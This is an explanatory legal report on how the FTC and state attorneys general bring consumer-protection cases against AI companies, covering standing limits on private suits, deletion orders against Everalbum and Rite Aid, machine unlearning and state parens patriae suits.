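# Public Enforcement by the FTC and State Attorneys General as an Alternative to Private AI Lawsuits

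## Why standing limits private AI suits more than government ones

Public enforcement is legal action by a government body to enforce the law on the public's behalf. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general bring such cases against AI companies under consumer protection law. The FTC is a federal agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, sues under the state's consumer protection statute, which usually prohibits the same kinds of conduct, and under other state laws.

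People who believe that an AI system has wronged them can also sue, but in federal court they must have standing. Article III of the Constitution limits federal judges to "Cases" and "Controversies", so a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can redress. Many complaints about AI do not fit this requirement well. A hiring model may rank thousands of people unfairly without any of them finding out, and a developer may take risks with everyone's safety.

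### Standing, claims and proof

Standing concerns whether a particular party may sue in a particular court. It is separate from whether the law gives that party a claim and whether the party can prove that the defendant broke the law. A suit against Eightfold AI, which sells software that assesses job applicants for employers, illustrates the difference. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who applied for jobs through Eightfold web addresses and never got an interview, sued in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on companies that sell reports about consumers. According to the National Law Review, they allege that the company scraped data about applicants and gave them match scores from zero to five. Kulp (2026) explained their theory in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*: a hidden hiring report calls for the same openness as a credit score.

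A lost job opportunity is a personal loss, so the plaintiffs have an argument for standing if they can link the loss to the scores. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold instead argued in its motion to dismiss that the Act does not cover software that employers use internally to analyze what applicants tell them. This objection challenges the claim itself, so if it succeeds, the plaintiffs lose no matter how much the software hurt them. If the case continues, they will still have to prove that Eightfold gathered the data they describe.

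Like private plaintiffs, government bodies must state a valid claim and prove it. The FTC, for instance, must show substantial injury to consumers before it can call a practice unfair. But that injury is an element of its claim, and the FTC itself need not have been injured.

### The 6,332 people who could not recover

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading modern case on what counts as an injury. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an add-on that checked a customer's name against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell him a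 car in February 2011.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for a class of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, which the Act allows without proof of loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, 5–4, that most of the class had no standing to recover anything.

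Before trial, the parties agreed that TransUnion sent reports with the alert to third parties for only 1,853 class members during the seven months at issue. The Court readily found that these people had suffered a concrete harm. A harm that is neither physical nor financial can be concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. For the other 6,332, the alert stayed in TransUnion's files. Defamation requires that someone other than the victim receive the statement, and the Court compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer.

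The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any moment. The Court accepted that a risk of harm can support a request for an injunction, an order to prevent the harm, if the risk is imminent and substantial, but it held that risk alone does not justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has no grounds to sue if the driver never hits her.

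The 6,332 also lost on their evidence. They argued that many of the alerts had probably gone out outside the seven months covered by the agreed figure, because the claim period was 46 months and people seldom request their credit file unless they are planning a purchase or a loan. The Court called this a serious argument but wanted proof that particular reports had reached a third party. Someone who suspects an unfair AI score would have the same trouble, since the vendor and its customers usually hold the records of who saw it.

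Four justices dissented. Justice Thomas argued that courts had for centuries let people sue over a breach of a duty owed to them individually, without showing further damage. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. The evidence supports her on this point, because TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly 23 percent of the class in seven months.

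The majority also held that Congress cannot turn a breach of a statute into an injury simply by declaring it one, so the right to sue that Congress had expressly given consumers was not enough on its own. Hua (2026) notes that this is a serious problem for data privacy statutes, which have often created new and "amorphous" injuries. The law review article *Privacy Standing* (2024) describes the case law since TransUnion as uncertain.

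### Scores, photos and catastrophes

To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must be the likely cause of that injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

A plaintiff usually cannot show injury from a wrong or biased score that nobody acts on. Marco Fernandez applied to rent an apartment in Maryland after returning from a Navy deployment in 2018. The owner relied on reports from the screening company RentGrow. Those reports wrongly linked Fernandez to the same Treasury list. According to McGlinchey's *4th Circuit Holds Rental Applicant Lacks Standing to Bring FCRA Claims*, the appeals court found no concrete injury because the undisputed evidence suggested that no third party had ever reviewed the match. On this reasoning, a company can send out a false flag without causing a concrete injury if nobody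 reads it.

When someone does act on a score, the injury is clear, but it belongs to the applicant. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) describes Mikhail Arroyo, a young man with disabilities who applied to move into his mother's building. The landlord turned him down after a screening program called CrimSafe flagged a criminal record. Arroyo had no conviction, only a dismissed theft charge. A fair-housing organization sued CoreLogic, the company behind the program. Whitford's *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal* (2026) reports that a federal appeals panel denied the organization standing in February 2026 and also rejected its theory of discrimination. Denying standing to such organizations weakens private enforcement, because a single applicant rarely sees enough decisions to notice a pattern. Causation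 is also difficult to show with scores, because a landlord or employer makes the final decision and can say that it would have refused the applicant anyway.

Using a face photo to train a model is harder to classify, and the nearest ruling concerns text. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in 2024 for using their articles to train ChatGPT. Copeland (2024), in *No Harm, No Standing (For Now)*, reports that the judge dismissed the case because they had not alleged an adequate injury. The judge also refused an injunction because the training data came from so many sources that ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any given article, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024). By the same logic, a person whose portrait is one of millions of training images would struggle to show harm if the model has never reproduced it. Redress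 is also difficult, because deleting one picture from a dataset does not remove what a finished model has already learned from it. The plaintiff has a stronger argument for standing if the developer measured the face to identify the person, since *TransUnion* lists intrusion on a person's private life among the traditional harms.

Suits over future catastrophe have fared worst. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer who had spent two years trying to get AI safety bills through the state legislature, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that one of these measures was a return to OpenAI's earlier pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

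The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in September of that year. The judge italicized "could", "may" and "potential" in the allegations because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" for standing. Hunt also had not explained how lost jobs or misinformation would affect one resident differently from any other, and expertise in AI safety did not make up for that. The request also failed on redress because an order against OpenAI would leave other companies free to offer comparable systems in Hawaii. Any developer in a crowded market could make the same argument, so the problem is hard for plaintiffs to avoid. The judge quoted a 2024 ruling in another suit against OpenAI, in which the court told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked for a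 restraining order, and in October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

### Why the federal government needs no private injury

The *TransUnion* majority thought the executive branch should decide whether to pursue companies that break the law without harming an identifiable person. "Private plaintiffs are not accountable to the people", the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, and are not charged with pursuing the public interest. Voters can punish a president whose agencies sue too often or too rarely, but they can't do the same to a class action lawyer. The majority reasoned that if Congress could let any unharmed citizen sue, it would be giving away part of the president's power to choose which cases to pursue.

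The federal government still needs an injury to sue in federal court, but a violation of its own law counts as one. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens accused a state agency, his former employer, of overstating staff hours to get more federal grant money. The Court found that this would cause the United States both a financial injury and "the injury to its sovereignty arising from violation of its laws".

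That phrase offers little support for civil enforcement. The Court added only that such an injury is enough for a criminal case, and Stevens's suit also involved missing money. Federal agencies still routinely bring civil suits over statutory violations, and defendants fight them on grounds other than standing. In October 2025, a federal judge in California let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proceed against a credit reporting agency under the same Act that Ramirez had used. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) describes the dispute as being about whether the Bureau had sued too late.

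A federal agency could therefore have sued over all 8,185 files in *TransUnion*. It would still have had to show that keeping a false alert on file, without sending it to anyone, violates the Act. The parties assumed that it does, and the Court took no position.

Governments can also lack standing, as two recent cases show. In April 2025 the federal government sued Hawaii to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies in its own courts. A year later the judge granted Hawaii's motion to dismiss. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026), the federal government had not shown a concrete injury because it was trying to predict the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody had yet filed. A similar federal suit against Michigan also failed for lack of standing, as Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026)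 notes. An agency that sued an AI developer over a feared disaster, without naming a law that the developer had broken or was about to break, would risk dismissal for the same reason.

The FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative law judge, with an appeal to its commissioners. Article III governs the judicial power of the federal courts, and an agency tribunal is not one of them, so the FTC does not have to prove standing there. If the company loses and appeals to a federal court, the company must show an injury, and the order against it is enough.

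State attorneys general are in a different position because federal law is not their states' own law. To sue in federal court, a state needs an injury of its own, which can be harm to its interest in its residents' well-being under the doctrine of parens patriae. Article III does not apply in state courts. The Florida Attorney General has since brought a complaint against OpenAI, which Hunt tried to sue as a private citizen.

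### Private routes around Article III

Like public enforcement, private suits in state court can avoid federal standing limits, because each state sets its own rules on who may sue, even under a federal statute. Justice Thomas warned in *TransUnion* that the company's win might be a "pyrrhic victory" for this reason. Consumers kept their statutory rights and could assert them in state court, and a defendant could not move the case to a federal court that had no power to hear it.

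Someone whose face has gone into a recognition system can meet Illinois's test for suing far more easily than the federal one. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts how companies collect and keep fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and it lets any "aggrieved" person sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had scanned her son's thumbprint for a season pass, allegedly without proper notice or consent. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that a person can sue without any "actual injury or adverse effect" beyond the violation itself, as Akin Gump's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) explains, and can seek up to $5,000 per violation under the Act as it then stood.

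In California, however, an appeals court held in October 2022 that plaintiffs under the Fair Credit Reporting Act need a concrete injury in state court too, though Littler reports that the state's appeals courts have split on the point. Defendants may also prefer federal court for other reasons. Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court, and by April 2026 the case was in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). If the federal judge found no standing, the usual result would be to send the case back to state court, which gives a defendant some reason not to challenge standing. In either court, the plaintiff also needs a claim, and a legislature can withhold one by writing a law that only the attorney general may enforce.

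Congress can also let a private person sue over an injury to the government. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, Stevens had lost nothing himself, but the False Claims Act let him sue in the government's name and keep a share of any recovery, generally between 15 and 30 percent. The Supreme Court treated this as a partial assignment of the government's claim for damages and found that he had standing. His suit still failed because the Act did not allow such suits against a state. Only a few statutes of this kind remain, and the Court left open whether they intrude on the president's powers. The False Claims Act also covers only fraud on the federal government, so it could be used against a vendor that lied to a federal agency about what its AI system does, but not against one that gave a job applicant an unfair score.

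## How the FTC brings an AI case and orders models deleted

The FTC brings AI cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Congress wrote the ban long before AI existed, but the FTC has applied it to face recognition, AI writing tools and false advertising about AI products. The FTC doesn't have to show that it was injured itself, so it can open a case before any customer has complained.

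### Demands for documents

An FTC case starts with an investigation, which is usually confidential. Staff can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Private plaintiffs have no such power before they sue, so someone who suspects an AI score is unfair must usually file a complaint and defeat a motion to dismiss before seeing the vendor's records.

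In 2026 the FTC used this power on two leading AI developers. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). The news came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Curi then reported for Axios that the FTC had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Curi's source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The FTC also planned to make top executives testify.

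The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint as of early December 2026.

### Deception and unfairness

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or was otherwise harmed.

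A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), it must be one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC took the view that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This helps the FTC act against AI harms spread too thinly for any one person to sue over.

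The word "likely" lets the FTC act before harm happens, but it does not cover every risk. In a case against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory that had exposed patient data, the FTC argued that a low probability of a very serious injury could be enough. A federal appeals court doubted this when it put the FTC's order on hold in 2016, because it did not think "likely" could describe something with a low likelihood. On that reading, the FTC could not call an AI product unfair for posing a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, however severe.

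The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, shows how the injury requirement can defeat a claim. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's review generator was unfair because it could produce unlimited reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the service. In December 2025, a commission with different members concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that anyone published a false one. The agency had also dismissed, without evidence, the tool's honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.

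The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness again (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The statute still covers harm that has not yet happened, but the FTC would need facts showing that the harm is probable. A count of generated reviews is weak evidence of probable harm if nobody knows whether or where the reviews were posted.

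### Agency or court

After an investigation, the commissioners vote on whether they have reason to believe the company broke the law. They can then bring the case before the FTC's own administrative law judge, which can end in an order to stop the practice, or ask a federal court for an injunction. The court can act quickly by issuing a temporary order and punish disobedience as contempt.

Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, often before the FTC has filed anything. Everalbum, a photo app company, settled through the FTC's own administrative process, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled in federal court.

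### Everalbum's photos

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. It turned the feature on for all mobile users, who could not turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking for permission, but only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union. Users elsewhere got the choice in April 2019. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered said no.

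For nine months of that period, Everalbum told users on a help page that they signaled their approval by turning face recognition on, though most users had not turned it on themselves. Everalbum also told people that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but the company kept all their photos until at least October 2019.

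Meanwhile, Everalbum combined millions of face images from users' photos with public images to build four datasets for developing its own face recognition. It discarded the technology it developed from the first two datasets. It used the technology from the fourth in the app and in products that its business brand, Paravision, sold for security and access control.

The FTC's two counts against Everalbum covered the misleading help page and the broken promise to delete photos. Neither count charged the company with unlawfully training a model, but the settlement still required it to delete models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defined "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever users, and gave Everalbum 90 days to delete all of it. The company also had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the strings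 of numbers that represent a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them. It had 30 days to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to provide a sworn statement for each deletion.

Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who had consented to face recognition, but not the models built from their photos. The technology developed from its fourth dataset fell within the order's definition, even though that dataset contained only those users' photos, because the pop-up had asked them whether the app could sort their albums and had not mentioned a commercial product. Even so, the order covered more than the technology "enhanced by any improperly obtained photos" that Chopra (2021) described in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*.

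Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, also pointed out that Everalbum had taken more care in the three states with biometric data laws than in the other states, where the people it misled lived.

The FTC published the agreement for 30 days of public comment and made the order final in May 2021. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The order lasts 20 years, during which FTC staff can demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agree, and pose as customers.

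Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, had to file a compliance report after one year. The FTC agreed to make it public at the request of a privacy group, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Paravision wrote only one sentence in the report about the deletions, saying it had confirmed them to the FTC on time. It also said that the technology it sold had not been trained on any Ever data. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the public evidence is the company's own statement. The deletion may also have had little effect on Paravision. The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, but a spokesperson told The Register that the company had already released a new model without Ever data in September 2020, according to the AI Incident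 Database.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged in a federal court complaint that staff had added tens of thousands of people to a watchlist, often from blurry images, under instructions to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Software compared the faces of people in the store with the list and sent alerts to employees' phones, generally without its confidence score. Rite Aid told employees to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

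The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it matched a single watchlist image more than 900 times, in over 130 stores across the country. According to the FTC's business blog, staff followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and turned them away without their medication. Many of these people might have had standing to sue, but Rite Aid told employees not to reveal the system, so a shopper had little chance of learning what had prompted the accusation.

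Rite Aid's use of face recognition affected some groups more than others. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Low confidence scores were more likely for alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for alerts about people with typically feminine names. Staff once called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

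The FTC's unfairness claim was that Rite Aid had used the technology without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false matches, so the agency did not need to prove an exact error rate. The company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked its mistakes afterwards, and its first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The FTC alleged that these failures "caused and were likely to cause substantial injury". If Rite Aid had fought the case, it could have argued that the harm was only emotional, which does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC's 1980 policy statement. But searches, police calls and missed medication go beyond emotional harm.

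The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's press release, the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. If it later adopts another biometric security system, it must test the system first, notify the people it enrolls, and shut the system down if inaccuracy puts consumers at risk. The court entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision* to update an earlier Rite Aid order.

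Lawyers call this kind of deletion order algorithmic disgorgement, and it served a different purpose in each case. Everalbum had to delete models because it had obtained the data by misleading people, regardless of how well the models worked. Rite Aid's main fault was using a bad system on its customers. The ban and the testing requirements mattered more there, because deletion alone would have left the company free to license another untested system. The deletion clause also covered only models "derived in whole or in part" from the images in Rite Aid's system, so a vendor could keep selling software trained only on other faces.

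### What it takes to delete a model

Training a model adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and each example slightly changes many of them, so a developer cannot remove one photo from a trained model as it could from a list. The surest way to remove the influence of some data is to delete the model and train a new one without it. The developer then has to pay for the computing again and needs good records of where each piece of data came from. It must also find backups, customers' copies and later models built from the deleted one.

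Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without fully retraining it. A developer can prepare for it by dividing the data into parts, training a small model on each part and combining their answers. To remove a photo, the developer retrains only the small model that learned from it. Developers cannot use this method on a model they have already trained in the ordinary way, so researchers use approximate methods that adjust the finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. Tests cannot easily prove that nothing remains, and further training sometimes brings the information back.

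Unlearning would not have satisfied the Everalbum order, because the order covered models that the company had developed "in part" with Ever photos, and unlearning does not change how a model was developed. A future order could allow unlearning, but the FTC would need a reliable way to check the result.

### Whether the remedy would survive a challenge

Mintz traces the deletion remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, although the law firm Perkins Coie thought the Everalbum settlement was the first of its kind when the FTC announced it. Later settlements with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and the education company Edmodo also required deletion. Winters (2024) notes in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that the FTC applied the idea to products made from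 location data in a 2024 order against the data broker X-Mode.

Supporters of model deletion argue that a company should not profit from breaking the law. Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and criticized earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep their algorithms. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* also argues that a company that deletes the photos but keeps the model keeps what it gained. Without model deletion, a developer could take data unlawfully, train on it and hand it back when training was done.

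The legal basis for deletion orders is less settled. Mintz reports that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, based them on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". But Section 5 does not mention deletion, and a company could argue that destroying a valuable product punishes past conduct.

The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) gave developers a possible argument against deletion orders. The FTC had won a $1.27 billion judgment against a payday lending business under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions in federal court. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize courts to order refunds or the surrender of profits, because an injunction governs future conduct. A developer could argue that algorithmic disgorgement, the forced deletion of a model, is the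 surrender of profits in another form. The FTC could reply that the developer is still using the model, so deletion stops a continuing wrong. That is a good answer for a face recognition model built on deceptively obtained images of faces, but a weaker one if the developer has already stopped using the model.

No court has had to choose between these arguments. Everalbum and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which had gone into bankruptcy, never answered the FTC's complaint. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of litigation, so their consent is weak evidence of what a judge would order if a company objected.

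Proportionality would be the hardest issue with a large general model. Paravision could replace a specialized face recognition model within its ordinary product cycle, but a leading language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and many businesses may depend on it. If the FTC again ordered the deletion of models built "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data, a developer could have to delete an entire model over a dataset that made up a thousandth of its training data. A court would probably look for a narrower remedy, such as approximate unlearning or a ban on using the data in the next model. But if large models were always spared deletion, the largest developers would have the least to fear from breaking the rules. The case for deletion is strongest when the unlawful data contributed much of the model's value.

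### Money, penalties and vague orders

Deletion matters more because the FTC has trouble recovering money. After *AMG Capital*, it can still seek refunds for victims of an unfair or deceptive practice, but it must usually win an administrative case first. It then has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Carelessly training a model might never meet that standard.

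The FTC also generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. Everalbum paid nothing, which Chopra called "unfortunate". Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains that Everalbum would owe penalties only if it broke the order. Each breach of an FTC order can cost more than $50,000. The FTC can also obtain penalties when a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's privacy, or knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a cease-and-desist order.

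Orders also have to be clear enough to enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it required the laboratory to have "reasonable" data security without specifying what that meant. An order to delete a particular model within 90 days avoids this problem. An order to run a sound testing program, like the one Rite Aid received, is easier to challenge as vague, so the FTC has to spell out what the company must test and when.

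### Orders under a new commission

Consent orders can last 20 years, but Rytr's lasted about one. The FTC set it aside on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The commissioners cited the weakness of the original complaint and President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* calls the reversal the FTC's first action under that plan. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the case in 2024. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the order.

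X, Elon Musk's social media company, has also asked the FTC to cancel an order over its use of personal data for ad targeting. MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026) reports that three senators urged the agency to refuse.

The president now has firmer control over the agency. In March 2025 Trump fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic commissioners. Their termination letters said their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Gibson Dunn's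 *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power".

This fits the argument in *TransUnion* that officials who answer to voters should decide which violations to pursue. It also lets a president remove commissioners for bringing a case against an AI company, or for declining to bring one. If the FTC drops a case, consumers cannot bring it themselves, because the FTC Act contains no private right of action.

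The FTC continues to bring AI cases under this arrangement. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The firms had sold an AI marketing service called "Active Listening", falsely claiming it could target ads using conversations picked up by smart devices. They had also falsely claimed that consumers had opted in (Radio & Television Business Report, *FTC, CMG Settle 'Active Listening' Customer Dupe Claims*, 2026). The payments show that the FTC can still obtain money by agreement, despite *AMG Capital*. The orders last 20 years, and each later breach carries a civil penalty (Rijo, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, 2026).

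Cox is poor evidence on whether the present commission would order a model deleted. The firms' offense was advertising a capability they did not have, so there was no model built on recorded conversations to delete. The best-known deletion orders all date from 2019 to 2024, and the remedy's two most prominent defenders on the commission, Chopra and Slaughter, have left. The commission could still demand deletion if it found unlawfully obtained training data in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have to reconcile that with the president's instruction not to burden AI innovation.

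## How a state attorney general sues an AI company

A president can tell the FTC not to burden AI companies but has no such power over state attorneys general, most of whom are elected by their own states' voters. By mid-November 2026, at least ten of them had sued OpenAI. An attorney general planning such a suit must choose a legal authority and a court, and both choices affect whether the state has to show standing.

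### Enforcing a statute or protecting residents

An attorney general who sues under a state consumer protection statute can usually ask for an order to stop the unfair or deceptive practice and a civil penalty for each violation. The state has its own interest in having companies obey its laws, so it does not matter whether any particular resident could have sued.

In a parens patriae suit, the state sues over harm to its residents as a whole. The doctrine gives the state a stake in the dispute but not a legal claim, so the attorney general must still identify a law that the company broke, such as a federal antitrust statute or the common law of nuisance. The attorney general can also enforce a state statute in the same complaint, for instance by seeking penalties under the statute along with repayment of what residents lost.

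The Supreme Court set out the modern test for parens patriae suits in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of violating federal labor law by favoring foreign workers over Puerto Ricans. The trial court dismissed the case partly because only 787 jobs were at stake in a population of about three million. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that a state must have an interest of its own and cannot just lend its name to private parties. This quasi-sovereign interest can be the health and economic well-being of its residents in general, or their fair treatment within the federal system. The harm must affect a substantial part of the population, but the Court set no minimum share and counted indirect effects, such as the harm to all Puerto Ricans from discrimination against a few hundred workers. It also suggested asking whether a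 state would likely pass a law to address the harm.

A chatbot that harms many residents fits this test well. Florida alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13, and that it has encouraged self-harm and violence. These are public health matters that legislatures often pass laws about. A chatbot that defamed one resident would not be enough, because the state would only be standing in for that person. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a few hundred applicants is a closer case, but *Snapp*, which involved 787 jobs, would help the state.

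Even under *Snapp*, a state that sued in federal court over a possible AI catastrophe would have to show that the harm was imminent, which Tamlyn Hunt failed to do in Hawaii.

States also generally cannot sue the federal government as parens patriae. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), reasoning that the federal government itself represents citizens in their relations with it. The Court repeated the rule in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). If a federal agency used a faulty AI system to cut off benefits, a state would need to show a loss of its own, such as higher spending on state welfare programs.

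### State court, federal court and removal

Attorneys general usually prefer their own state's courts. Article III does not apply there, the judges work with state law every day, and the jurors are local. A federal case can also be transferred to another state. Texas and other states sued Google in a Texas federal court in 2020 over its advertising business, relying partly on federal antitrust law. A judicial panel sent the case to New York to join similar private suits. It returned to Texas only in 2023, after Congress exempted antitrust cases brought by states from such transfers.

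Florida had a related problem when it sued Meta under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. COPPA lets states sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that the judge ruled states must generally bring these suits where the defendant is located, so Florida would have to refile its COPPA claim somewhere such as Northern California.

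A defendant that prefers federal court can try to remove the case there, but the federal court must have the power to hear it. Companies often remove private suits on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. This ground does not work against a state, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled out another way for defendants to move a state's lawsuit to federal court. Mississippi had sued makers of LCD screens for fixing prices, seeking repayment for itself and residents who had bought the screens. The companies moved the case to federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act, which covers "mass actions" in which 100 or more people have their money claims tried together. An appeals court sided with the companies, reasoning that the residents were the real claimants. The Supreme Court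 unanimously reversed, holding that the 100 people must be actual plaintiffs and that Mississippi was the only one. An attorney general can therefore seek money for a million chatbot users without the suit becoming a mass action.

Defendants' main remaining argument for removal is that the state's claim really depends on federal law. If that argument succeeds, the state needs standing in federal court. It can point to its interest in enforcing its own statutes, which *Snapp* recognized as a sovereign interest, and to parens patriae for its residents' losses. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether every breach of a state consumer law injures the state for Article III purposes. This uncertainty is riskier for a state that chose federal court, because it could lose the case outright, whereas a removed case would normally go back to state court.

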